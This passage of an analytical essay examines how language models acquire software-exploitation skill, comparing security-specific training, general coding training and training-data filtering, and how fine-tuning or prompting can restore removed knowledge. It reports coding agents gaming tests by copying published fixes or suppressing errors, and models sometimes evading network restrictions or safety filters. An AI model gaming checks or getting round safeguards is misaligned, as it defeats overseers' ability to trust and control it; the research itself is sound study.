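Comparing the successes with the failure suggests three conditions for this training to work. The most basic is a source of successful attempts to learn from. In reinforcement learning, that source has to be the starting model. Muzsai and colleagues restricted training to easy puzzles because, on harder ones, the model rarely found the answer and instead earned its points from format and working code. The Princeton model could learn from its own attempts because it already solved more than half of its challenges. CTF-Dojo took its attempts from stronger models, but even they solved many challenges only once in 12 attempts.

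Training also requires a reliable way to tell success from failure. A hidden string provides one, but the model can find it in an unintended way. The second version of TarantuBench therefore releases the string only after the model has completed certain steps, and separately compares the model's requests with the expected route. TarantuBench acknowledges that neither check is perfect.

The examples must also be varied enough that memorising them is not the easiest way to improve. This is probably why 33 successes spread across Princeton's development set helped, while hundreds of successes on two web puzzles did not. Zhuo and colleagues changed details such as file locations and network settings between attempts. Given four attempts at each challenge, DeepSeek-V3-0324 solved 217 challenges with these changes and 156 without them, partly because a new configuration sometimes fixed a faulty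 one.

These conditions are not always enough. OpenAI had a dependable check, a range of challenges and a model, gpt-oss, that sometimes succeeded, yet training barely improved it. The smaller models had probably received much less training as agents than gpt-oss, so they may have had more room to improve by correcting simple mistakes.

### What newer work has found

Small models now start from a much higher level. According to *Feyospace-v1* (2026), Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 19.68% on NYU CTF Bench before other developers trained it further. CTF-Dojo's best model scored 10.4% after training, about half as much, although the two studies used different software to run the agents. Two models built from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B scored 4.79% and 23.40%, so further training can weaken hacking ability as well as strengthen it.

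Security training still produces gains on newer models. *CT0* (2026) reports that training raised a four-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's score from 7.6% to 21.1% on Cybench's subtasks, which divide each challenge into smaller steps. Training models to imitate worked examples also still works well. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a project that fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 1,000 examples of breaking into test systems. The model then completed 72.72% of the tasks in the AutoPenBench benchmark, more than twice its original score.

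Fine-tuning can produce equally large gains on defensive work. *CVE-Factory* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on about 4,000 recorded attempts to repair known vulnerabilities, and the model's score on one benchmark rose from 5.29% to 35.79%. Before fine-tuning, the model submitted its repairs without testing them, so part of the increase may come from learning to test them, much as learning to wait for its code to run helped the Random-Crypto model.

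Some newer evidence favours the view that training creates attack capability. Pentest-R1, an agent trained first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning in a live environment, performed substantially worse without the second stage. According to the survey, this confirms that the agent discovered attack sequences that were not in the human examples. That may be true, but the result would be the same if reinforcement learning had only made the agent more reliable at sequences it could already produce.

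A stronger reason to doubt that training only brings out existing ability comes from work outside security. Zhu and colleagues repeated their comparison of trained and untrained agents with two other reinforcement learning algorithms and two other starting models. The trained agents still solved more tasks than their starting models as the number of attempts grew. The model trained on Random-Crypto also acted over several turns, but Muzsai and colleagues allowed it only eight attempts, so their results cannot show whether the same holds for breaking ciphers.

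## Two accounts of how frontier models learned to exploit software

The small models improved because researchers gave them hacking exercises. By 2026, much stronger models could attack real software, and two developers gave different accounts of how their models had learned to do it. Anthropic wrote that it had not set out to teach Claude Mythos Preview this skill. Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, rewarded its MiMo-V2.6 models for triggering real software flaws.

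Anthropic's account may give the reassuring argument only limited support. A model that becomes a capable attacker without being deliberately taught to attack presumably has less to gain from such teaching, but its ability need not come from pretraining. It could have developed later, while the model practised writing and repairing software.

### Anthropic's statement

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They call the capabilities "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" and add that the same improvements made the model better at fixing flaws.

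The capabilities in question mainly involve writing exploits, which are working attacks that use a flaw. CyberGym's tasks end once the program crashes. In one experiment, the models started from flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs web pages' code. Mozilla had fixed these flaws in the next version. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and got partway on another 29 attempts.

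In a broader test on about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects, Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash a model could cause from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, full control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest tiers and one at tier 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest tiers, a little over twice as many, but the difference was much larger at tier 5, which Mythos Preview reached on ten targets and Opus 4.6 on none.

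Mythos Preview cannot simply have remembered these attacks. Carlini and colleagues had it search for flaws that nobody had reported, and it found one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the flaw was public but the method was not. One of the researchers who built the test had privately discussed the same approach with another expert, and they had dismissed it as too complex, but the model made it work. Mythos Preview may well have learned the general techniques in pretraining, but it had to work out how to combine them.

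The word "explicitly" does not rule out some security training. A developer could include security exercises in a large collection of coding tasks without intending to produce a model that writes browser exploits. Carlini and colleagues do not list the tasks used to train Mythos Preview. The newsletter item *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported that Anthropic had not trained the model on security-related tasks, which is a stronger claim than Anthropic's.

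Some independent evidence supports the idea that the skill came with general ability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* argues that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months with Mythos Preview, as measured by an index that combines many kinds of benchmark. A jump in hacking ability alone would have suggested special training instead.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

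Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was much better at both finding and exploiting flaws. The public evidence is considerably stronger for the claim about exploiting them.

Some of the best evidence comes from ExploitBench, which Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley built around 41 flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 along with the developers' fix and has to build an exploit. A program checks for 16 capabilities, from reaching the flawed code to running any code the attacker chooses (arbitrary code execution). The score is the average share of the 16 that a model reaches, so a model can score a third or more without ever completing an attack.

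Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview achieved arbitrary code execution on 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model they compared achieved this on any of them with the standard software, though one did on two flaws with a proprietary set-up. On ExploitGym, which covers 898 flaws in a wider range of software, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15.

In June 2026, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of them measuring exploitation, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some commentators had found the two models about equal, partly because they used results from an early version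 of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

Epoch AI had no benchmark of this kind for finding flaws that was still hard enough to be useful, so it looked at 21 organisations. Their count of serious recorded vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model to organisations that searched their own code, so the counts could have risen because organisations searched more, even if the model was no better at finding flaws.

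Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, offers a partial check on this because other AI tools had already searched its code. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. But curl is only one project, and its code had been inspected so thoroughly that there may have been little left to find. Overall, Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage was more in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious.

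This pattern fits the opposing argument's second premise, that a model may manage the separate steps of an attack and still almost never complete the sequence. Opus 4.6 had found the Firefox flaws itself but could rarely turn one into a finished exploit. A few months later, Mythos Preview, another general-purpose model, could. Something in its development supplied that ability, but Anthropic's tests compare finished models, so they cannot show which stage of training it was.

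### Models that Anthropic kept away from security tasks

Anthropic has been more specific about its later models. While training Opus 4.7, it experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's hacking ability, according to the announcement reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says that the company intentionally avoided training Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on security tasks. This is a stronger statement than the one about Mythos Preview, and it makes Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 the closest thing to a natural experiment on the effects of general training.

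The table compares them with Mythos 5, which Anthropic released to selected partners in June 2026. The results come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 and were measured with safeguards switched off. CyScenarioBench tests attacks with several dependent stages.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, average score | 40% | 70% | 78% |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 |
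| Firefox 147, working exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Open-source projects, targets fully controlled | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| CyScenarioBench, share of attempts solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

The number of complete exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99 between two models that Anthropic says it deliberately did not train on security tasks. If that description is accurate, targeted training is not necessary for a very large gain in attack ability. Leaving out such training does not guarantee a gain, because Sonnet 5, whose security skill Anthropic also attributes to general ability, completed no exploits on the same benchmark.

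It is less clear why Opus 5 remained behind Mythos 5. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes part of the gap to Anthropic having avoided security training for Opus 5. This may be right, but it assumes that Mythos 5 had such training. The training section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 neither mentions security tasks nor rules them out. The models probably also differ in size, since Anthropic sells Opus 5 at half the price of Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with extra safeguards. Mowshowitz suggests that the hardest tasks benefit from a larger model.

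Even if security training explained the whole gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, it would account for less than general improvement did on two of the tests. On the Firefox test, Opus 5 produced 109 more exploits than Opus 4.8 and 90 fewer than Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, it gained 97 over Opus 4.8 and was 33 short of Mythos 5. On the open-source projects and CyScenarioBench, the gap to Mythos 5 was larger than the gain over Opus 4.8, so targeted training could still matter a lot for the hardest attacks.

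Anthropic says that Opus 5 comes close to Mythos 5 at finding flaws and is well behind only at exploiting them. On the open-source projects, the two models caused some kind of crash on 79.4% and 80.0% of targets. Both may have found nearly everything the test could reveal, so the close scores are weaker evidence of equal skill than they look.

All of this depends on what Anthropic counts as a security task. Repairing a memory error is ordinary programming, but it teaches a model how memory errors work. Outsiders cannot inspect the training data to see how much such work Opus 5 did.

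### Xiaomi's deliberate training

*MiMo-V2.6* gives much more detail about what its models practised. Xiaomi trained them by reinforcement learning on a mix of tasks, 68% of them coding and 4% security. Each batch contained 1,568 tasks, with 16 attempts at each. If every batch had the same mix, that comes to about 1,000 attempts at security tasks per training step, or about 30,000 over 30 steps.

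The security tasks all involved reproducing a known vulnerability, as in CyberGym, except that the model also received the compiled program. These tasks suit reinforcement learning because software can detect a crash automatically and Google's OSS-Fuzz project has recorded tens of thousands of confirmed flaws, far more than hacking competitions could supply.

The difficulty is that a complicated program can crash in dozens of ways. If any crash earned a reward, the model would learn to cause the easiest one. Xiaomi therefore compares each crash with the original record of the flaw. Both come from sanitizers, tools that watch a program's use of memory and report what went wrong and where. The attempt succeeds only if two details match:

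- The type of error is the same, such as writing past the end of a block of memory.
- The crash happens in the same place, which Xiaomi takes to be the last of the project's own functions to run before the crash.

Xiaomi rejected CyberGym's method of comparing the program before and after its repair, because an incomplete repair can make a correct answer look wrong and an unrelated change between the versions can alter the verdict. It also rejected language models as judges, because they gave different verdicts on the same input. Its own rule takes little compute and always gives the same answer, but it can be wrong because two different flaws of the same type could crash in the same function, and one flaw could crash in more than one place.

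#### Before and after

The next table compares Xiaomi's new models with their predecessor and with Opus 5, using the scores in Xiaomi's report. SEC Bench Pro tests how well models reproduce complex vulnerabilities, and DeepSWE tests how well they complete long programming tasks. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has about three times as many parameters as MiMo-V2.6-Flash.

| Test | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Opus 5 |
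|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 40.0% | 95.1% | 94.0% | not given |
| SEC Bench Pro | 17.7% | 47.5% | 66.3% | not given |
| ExploitGym | 0.2% | 6.0% | 17.8% | 22.1% |
| ExploitBench | 16.6% | 25.3% | 47.9% | 70.0% |
| DeepSWE | 19.0% | 67.9% | 71.9% | 74.0% |

Every security score rose, including on the two exploitation benchmarks, although the security practice had involved only triggering flaws. The Pro model's 17.8% on ExploitGym is about the same as Mythos Preview's result in spring 2026 (157 of 898 tasks), though the time limits may have differed. The higher exploitation scores could reflect transfer from triggering flaws to exploiting them, but they could equally reflect better programming, since the DeepSWE score rose even more.

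Xiaomi does not report results for a version of the large models trained without the security tasks, which were 4% of the total, so its results cannot separate these explanations. MiMo-V2.6-Pro already scored 58.4% on DeepSWE before reinforcement learning began, so about three quarters of its coding gain over the previous model came from earlier stages. Xiaomi does not give matching figures for the security benchmarks, so its results also cannot show how much reinforcement learning as a whole contributed to the security scores.

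Some of the tests also closely resemble the training tasks. CyberGym, many of ExploitGym's tasks and Xiaomi's training tasks all take their flaws from OSS-Fuzz, and Xiaomi describes no step to keep the training and test flaws separate. The ExploitBench result is more persuasive evidence of a general skill, because V8 flaws require more specialised work.

On Xiaomi's internal security benchmark, the Pro model's score rose from 0.0% to 80.2%. But MiMo-V2.5-Pro could solve 40% of CyberGym, so it evidently had some ability to reproduce vulnerabilities. Its initial zero may have had more to do with how the internal benchmark worked than with a lack of security skill.

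The difference between Flash and Pro is more informative. They scored almost the same on CyberGym, and Flash was only four points behind on DeepSWE, yet Pro solved about three times as much of ExploitGym. Skill at triggering flaws and programming was evidently not enough for Flash to match Pro at writing exploits. Pro, the larger model, presumably stores more knowledge or can keep track of more at once. This supports Mowshowitz's suspicion that model size matters.

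Opus 5 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro had similar DeepSWE scores, but Opus 5 scored 22 points higher on ExploitBench even though it had no security training. MiMo's deliberate practice at triggering flaws did not make up for whatever other advantages Opus 5 had, though MiMo might have scored much lower without it.

#### A small model with separate stages

Xiaomi also trained a nine-billion-parameter model in stages that are easier to compare. It started from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, which solved 5.7% of a small set of vulnerability-reproduction tasks. Fine-tuning on examples from Xiaomi's larger models raised this to 31.3%, and reinforcement learning on roughly a thousand security tasks then raised it to 47.0%.

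The first gain, of 25.6 points, came from fine-tuning on outside information, including 11 billion tokens of security work, about 14% of the total. The second gain, of 15.7 points, came from reward alone, so the model must have found the successful approaches itself. These scores are averages over three attempts, not pass@k at a large k, so the fine-tuned model might have solved many of the same tasks with more tries. The test tasks were also of the same kind as the training tasks, and Xiaomi did not report how the security-trained model performed on anything else, so transfer is untested here too.

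### Could coding practice have taught it?

If Opus 5 had no security training, something else must explain why it is so much better at exploitation than Opus 4.8. One hypothesis is that reinforcement learning on code trains adversarial reasoning as a by-product. A coding task usually rewards any program that passes a set of tests, so a model can pass either by solving the problem properly or by finding a gap between what the tests check and what the task requires. When the gap is easier to find than the solution, training reinforces looking for gaps. Much of an attacker's work is also looking for what the designer of a check missed.

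On this hypothesis, models learned facts about software and attacks in pretraining, but acquired the habit of searching for weaknesses from later training that rewarded them for code. A model could then lack an ability after pretraining and gain it later, even though no developer explicitly trained it. The evidence for this hypothesis is indirect.

Xiaomi's coding tasks do show that models look for such gaps. When asked to repair a bug in an old version of a program, some of its agents downloaded a newer version and copied the fix. Others searched for the original developers' discussion of the problem. Xiaomi removed leaked solutions from the training environments, then set another agent to look for ways to cheat. That agent found many that Xiaomi had not seen before, and Xiaomi had to repeat the process until no more turned up.

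Xiaomi's comparison of two coding-only training runs is more relevant. One run rewarded solutions only for passing tests, while the other also used a second model to inspect solutions and lower the reward for poor ones. Models in the tests-only run increasingly used workarounds to pass, such as suppressing errors or changing settings specifically for the evaluation, so pressure to pass tests had made this behaviour more common. But Xiaomi did not test whether these models also became better at security. Downloading a published fix or suppressing an error takes far less skill than exploiting a browser, so a model could learn all these shortcuts and still be a poor attacker.

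Anthropic's observations are also suggestive at best. Its system card for Mythos 5 reports that the model's awareness of being graded increased during training. In fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic checked, Opus 5 tried to get around network restrictions or safety filters to finish a user's task. Mythos 5 did so at a similar rate but is considerably better at exploitation, so a tendency to work around obstacles does not seem to be a good guide to how well a model exploits software.

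Ordinary debugging may be a better explanation. A programmer repairing a crash has to work out which input causes it and what the program was doing at the time, and someone who wants to exploit the crash needs the same understanding. Long coding tasks also train a model to test its guesses, notice failures and try something else, the abilities gpt-oss seemed to lack when OpenAI gave it security practice. Debugging and persistence would account for Anthropic's "code, reasoning, and autonomy" without any special tendency to look for loopholes.

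Both explanations predict that coding practice improves attack skill, and Xiaomi's small model would be a good way to test this. Xiaomi trained separate versions of it on coding and on security, but reported only coding scores for the coding version. Running that version on the security tasks would show whether it beats its starting score of 31.3%. A second experiment could separate the effect of loophole-seeking from that of debugging. Researchers would train one version on coding tasks with tests that are easy to cheat, and another on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. If the first became the better attacker, that would directly support the loophole-seeking explanation.

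Outsiders could run these experiments, because Xiaomi has released the fine-tuned model, the tasks and the training software. Qwen3.5-9B would be a better starting point, though, because the fine-tuned model has already been trained on billions of tokens of security work.

### Kimi K3

Anthropic's account implies that models with similar general ability should be similarly good at exploitation. Moonshot's Kimi K3 looks like a counterexample. According to the newsletter item *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, it ranked fourth on the testing company Artificial Analysis's general index of model ability. But it scored only 32% on ExploitBench when UK AISI and CAISI tested it in July 2026. Xiaomi's comparison gives 70.0% for Opus 5, 78.0% for Fable 5 and 78.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

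Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution on any of the benchmark's 41 flaws. On the simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, while the strongest US models reached step 28.5.

Refusals do not seem to explain the gap, because Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the testers could run. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability is uncertain because it rests on ExploitBench alone. However, the network test also showed a gap in the same direction, so the gap is unlikely to be specific to one benchmark.

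A lack of security training is another possible explanation for the gap. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which had such training, scored 16 points higher on ExploitBench. But UK AISI and CAISI do not say what Kimi K3 was trained on, and Opus 5 reached 70% without training on security tasks, so a lack of such training cannot explain the gap by itself.

A more speculative explanation relies on a claim by the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Fable 5, that is, by training it on Fable 5's outputs. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench. Its outputs would therefore have included plenty of good programming but very few exploits, and training on them would produce this combination of strengths and weaknesses. The timing makes the claim doubtful, though. Braden Hancock of the Laude Institute pointed out that Fable 5 had been public for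 only a few weeks, which was too short a time to collect the data, train a model and release it.

The simplest explanation is that Kimi K3 was some months behind the leading models, and its rank on a general index did not show this. In Anthropic's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 34% on ExploitBench and Opus 4.8 scored 40%, so Kimi K3's 32% is not unusual for a strong general model from earlier in the year. Opus 4.8 also almost never completed an exploit, succeeding in only two of 410 attempts.

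The number of exploits a model completes appears to jump once it is good enough at the steps leading up to them. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the average ExploitBench score less than doubled, while the number of complete exploits rose almost fiftyfold. A modest lag in general ability could therefore explain why Kimi K3 failed to complete an exploit for any of the 41 flaws. If so, that failure is consistent with Anthropic's account and gives little reason to expect that Kimi K3's successors will need security training to do better.

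## Removing attack material from training

If attack skill comes with general ability, as Anthropic's account implies, removing attack material from training should reduce that skill only slightly. Moonshot tried this in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, removing security material from two stages of training but keeping general coding. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real flaws, Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks, the released K3.1 Pro solved 81%, and a version of K3.1 Pro trained with the security material solved 90.5% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

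Most of the gain over K3 therefore did not depend on the material Moonshot removed. That material's contribution is harder to quantify, and it also depends on what K3 had already learned.

### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3, with far more computing spent on reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. K3.1 Pro therefore has the same pretraining as K3, including any text about software flaws and attacks.

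*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) summarises the security section of Moonshot's announcement. Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as post-training grew. It traced this to a number of security tasks used for reinforcement learning and to security content in the data for mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining in which developers feed the model a larger share of high-quality and specialised text. Moonshot removed both the tasks and the content.

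According to Maier, nobody deliberately trained the model to hack. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* likewise describes the material as having ended up in the training data naturally. That is plausible for text, since any large collection of writing about software will discuss security, but less plausible for reinforcement learning, where somebody has to build or choose a working environment and an automatic check for each task. The unfiltered version is probably best thought of as a general coding model with some training on security tasks.

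According to Maier, the test, xdev-bench-hard, uses recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and Node.js, which runs JavaScript programs on servers. The usual protections against exploitation are switched on. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to make the software run code that the model supplies. This is much harder than causing a crash, which is all that CyberGym requires.

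Public benchmarks also show that the released model is a capable attacker. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report from IT之家, lists scores of 20.7% on ExploitGym and 74.7% on ExploitBench, where K3 had scored 32% in the UK and US evaluation. Both scores are higher than those of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, even though Xiaomi deliberately trained that model to trigger flaws. But the comparison between the filtered and unfiltered versions covers only Moonshot's internal test, so everything that follows about the filter's effect rests on that test.

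### Three ways to divide the gain

The unfiltered version scored 57.2 percentage points above K3, and the released model scored 47.7 points above it. By this measure, the security material accounts for the 9.5-point difference, or about 17% of the gain.

Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% of tasks for the unfiltered version to 19.0% for the released model. The effect looks small in percentage points partly because the models were near the top of the scale. The released model scored 81.0%, so no training could have added more than 19 points, and the security material added half of that.

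A third method uses the odds of success, meaning the number of successes for each failure. K3 had odds of 0.5, the released model 4.3 and the unfiltered version 9.5. Everything else that changed between K3 and K3.1 Pro multiplied the odds by about 8.5, and the security material multiplied them by a further 2.2. Logarithms turn these multiplications into additions, so that they can be expressed as shares:

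share due to the material = ln(9.5 / 4.3) / ln(9.5 / 0.5) ≈ 0.80 / 2.95 ≈ 27%

Failure rates can also be compared on a logarithmic scale. The failure rate halved about 1.8 times between K3 and the released model, and halved once more with the security material.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | K3.1 Pro, released | K3.1 Pro, unfiltered | Material's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 33.3% | 81.0% | 90.5% | 17% |
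| Odds of success, log scale | 0.5 | 4.3 | 9.5 | 27% |
| Tasks failed, log scale | 66.7% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 36% |

These shares measure different things, and which one matters depends on the attacker's situation. An attacker with a hundred unrelated targets of this difficulty would break into about 81 instead of about 90, a loss of roughly a tenth. An attacker who needs five such exploits in a row would succeed about 35% of the time instead of 61%, if the steps are independent.

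Allowing three attempts per task can also hide part of a difference in reliability. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, success rates of 33.3%, 81.0% and 90.5% within three attempts would correspond to about 13%, 43% and 54% on a single attempt. The gap between the two versions of K3.1 Pro would then be 12 points, and the material's share of the gain would be about 28% instead of 17%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so these figures are only a guide.

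Even with an agreed scale, there might be no single share, because general training and security practice may teach some of the same things. Suppose Moonshot had given K3 only the security material and its score had risen to 60%. The material would then have added nearly 27 points to a model without the general training, but only 9.5 points to a model with it. The smaller figure is the relevant one for a developer who already has a strong coding model and is deciding whether to add security training.

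### Possibly two tasks

All of these calculations treat the scores as exact, but the scores are probably very rough because Moonshot's test seems to have only 21 tasks. Besides the three scores above, published results on the test include 57.1% for GLM-5.3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. All five scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21 (7, 12, 17, 18 and 19), which would be unlikely to happen by chance if the test were much larger.

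If so, the filtered model solved two fewer tasks than the unfiltered one. Suppose the two versions agreed on the other 19. When two equally good models disagree on two tasks, the same model will succeed on both half the time, so the result is very weak evidence that the filter had any effect, and equally weak evidence that the effect was small. A score of 17 out of 21 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 92%.

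The improvement over K3 is ten tasks, which is much harder to attribute to chance. So there is fairly good evidence that a model can become far better at exploitation without security material in the later stages of training. But there is little evidence here of how much better the model would have become with that material.

ExploitGym would be a more sensitive test because it has 898 flaws and the released model solves only about a fifth of them, leaving plenty of room for a stronger version to do better. Running the unfiltered version on it would show whether the filter's effect is real.

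### Why K3 is a loose baseline

Treating K3 as the starting point assumes that it had no attack training of its own, which may be false. If K3's mid-training or reinforcement learning also included security material, that material contributed to the 33.3%, and K3.1 Pro may have inherited its effects. Moonshot's filter would then have removed only the new security training, and the 81.0% would be the score of a model that still had some attack training.

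The 47.7-point gap between K3 and the released model also reflects several changes. K3.1 Pro had much more reinforcement learning, and IT之家 reports that Moonshot replaced some of K3's attention layers with a kind that needs less compute. As with Opus 5, some of the remaining coding tasks may have been close to security work.

The comparison between the two versions of K3.1 Pro is better controlled but may not be exact, because the Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* describes the unfiltered version only as similar. If Moonshot removed the security tasks without replacing them, the released model had slightly less training overall, which could explain part of its lower score.

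A cleaner experiment would start with a model whose later training had included no security material and compare four versions of it: one with no further training, one with general coding practice, one with security practice, and one with both. Moonshot's results cover versions resembling three of these, but not the one with security practice alone, which would show how far the two kinds of training overlap.

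### What the filter was for

ABC Color's *La china Moonshot dice que ha limitado capacidades de ciberataque* (2026) reports that Moonshot accepts K3.1 Pro can still find security flaws. According to The Indian Express, the company aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Maier reports Moonshot's claim that K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months.

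By this standard, the filter made little difference to what an attacker could download. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, already scored 85.7% on the same test. The unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have beaten it, apparently by a single task.

The filter's effect may also be temporary. Moonshot published the weights in early November, and according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the licence allows anyone to fine-tune the model. Someone could therefore try to train it on the kind of material the filter removed. With 2.8 trillion parameters and about 5.6 terabytes of weights at full precision, the model would need a lot of hardware to fine-tune, but a well-funded attacker could rent it. The filter's protection then depends on how much training it would take to undo its effect.

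### Relearning effort

The amount of training needed to restore a missing ability is also evidence about whether the model ever lost it. This applies Donoway and colleagues' reasoning about excess description length to abilities that someone has tried to remove. Recovery can take from a few dozen examples to millions of words of relevant text.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied knowledge related to biological threats at both ends of the scale. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

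Some methods suppress knowledge after a model has learned it. One of the strongest, circuit breaking, trains the model to scramble its internal signals when it processes text on a forbidden subject, while leaving its handling of other text alone. The model then answers dangerous questions badly. But O'Brien and colleagues report that in earlier research, even the best of these methods withstood fine-tuning on at most dozens or hundreds of examples.

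Attack material can also be removed before training, so that the model never reads it. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. For the filtered models, they had another language model compile a list of terms from 24,453 scientific papers related to biological threats. Software then flagged any training document that contained at least two of the terms. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the main pretraining data and 9% of the specialised text used afterwards. A milder version restored the flagged documents in the specialised text that a second model classified as harmless. The filtered models trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one, so a shortage of training cannot explain any difference between them.

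Most of the evidence comes from WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

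#### Trying to put the knowledge back

The team then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of papers that the filter had removed. The filtered models were still substantially resistant at the end. They had withstood more than ten times as much training as models protected by the suppression methods could.

A second experiment tests more directly whether the knowledge is missing or only suppressed. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles with no dangerous biology in them. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, and the models that relied on it could answer the biology questions again. The articles could hardly have taught them so much specialised biology that fast, so the knowledge must have survived the suppression. The filtered models didn't improve at all.

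A model that has learned facts but withholds them is clearly different from one that lacks them, and the amount of training a model needs before it can state the facts can show which kind it is. Deep Ignorance also suggests that a developer has to remove nearly all of the relevant material to keep a model from learning it, which may be why halving some of gpt-oss's biology data had no visible effect.

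O'Brien and colleagues note that ten thousand training steps took about 17 hours on two powerful Nvidia chips, and that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run several thousand. They expect getting good data to be harder. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and collecting truly dangerous material would take more expertise.

That obstacle is much smaller in computer security, where CTF-Dojo's source archive and Xiaomi's training tasks are both public. Someone who wanted to give K3.1 Pro the practice it missed would not have to build all the material from scratch.

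Relearning effort is an imperfect measure because it depends on the method of attack, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that a better method than theirs might recover more. Scores may also rise even when a model has not recovered the missing knowledge. In a separate experiment, the team trained filtered models on deliberately false biology, expecting to reduce their knowledge further, but the models' scores often rose. False statements should not teach correct facts, so the team suspects that the training made the models better at guessing which answer looked right.

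#### Protein models

A result from October 2026 falls between the two extremes. The UK's AI Security Institute studied protein models, which learn from protein sequences rather than text. It found that filtering their training data was effective, but that the effect might not survive fine-tuning.

This need not conflict with Deep Ignorance. In both cases somebody supplies the missing data, and filtering may hold up better when the model needs more of it. A protein model that has learned the general patterns of proteins may need only a modest number of new sequences to extend them to a group it has never seen, whereas a language model has to learn each unfamiliar fact more or less separately. If this explanation is right, filtering protects less when the missing material resembles what the model already knows. It would then be a poor way to prevent attack skill, which seems to share so much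 with ordinary programming.

### Supplying the information in the prompt

Filtering also left models able to use information supplied in the prompt, which resistance to fine-tuning cannot prevent. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and tested the models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well with the abstract, because they could read and use the facts they lacked as easily as any other model.

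Circuit breaking worked better here because it interfered with the model's handling of the subject wherever the information came from. Combining it with filtering therefore protected against more kinds of attack than either method alone. But every defence failed when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

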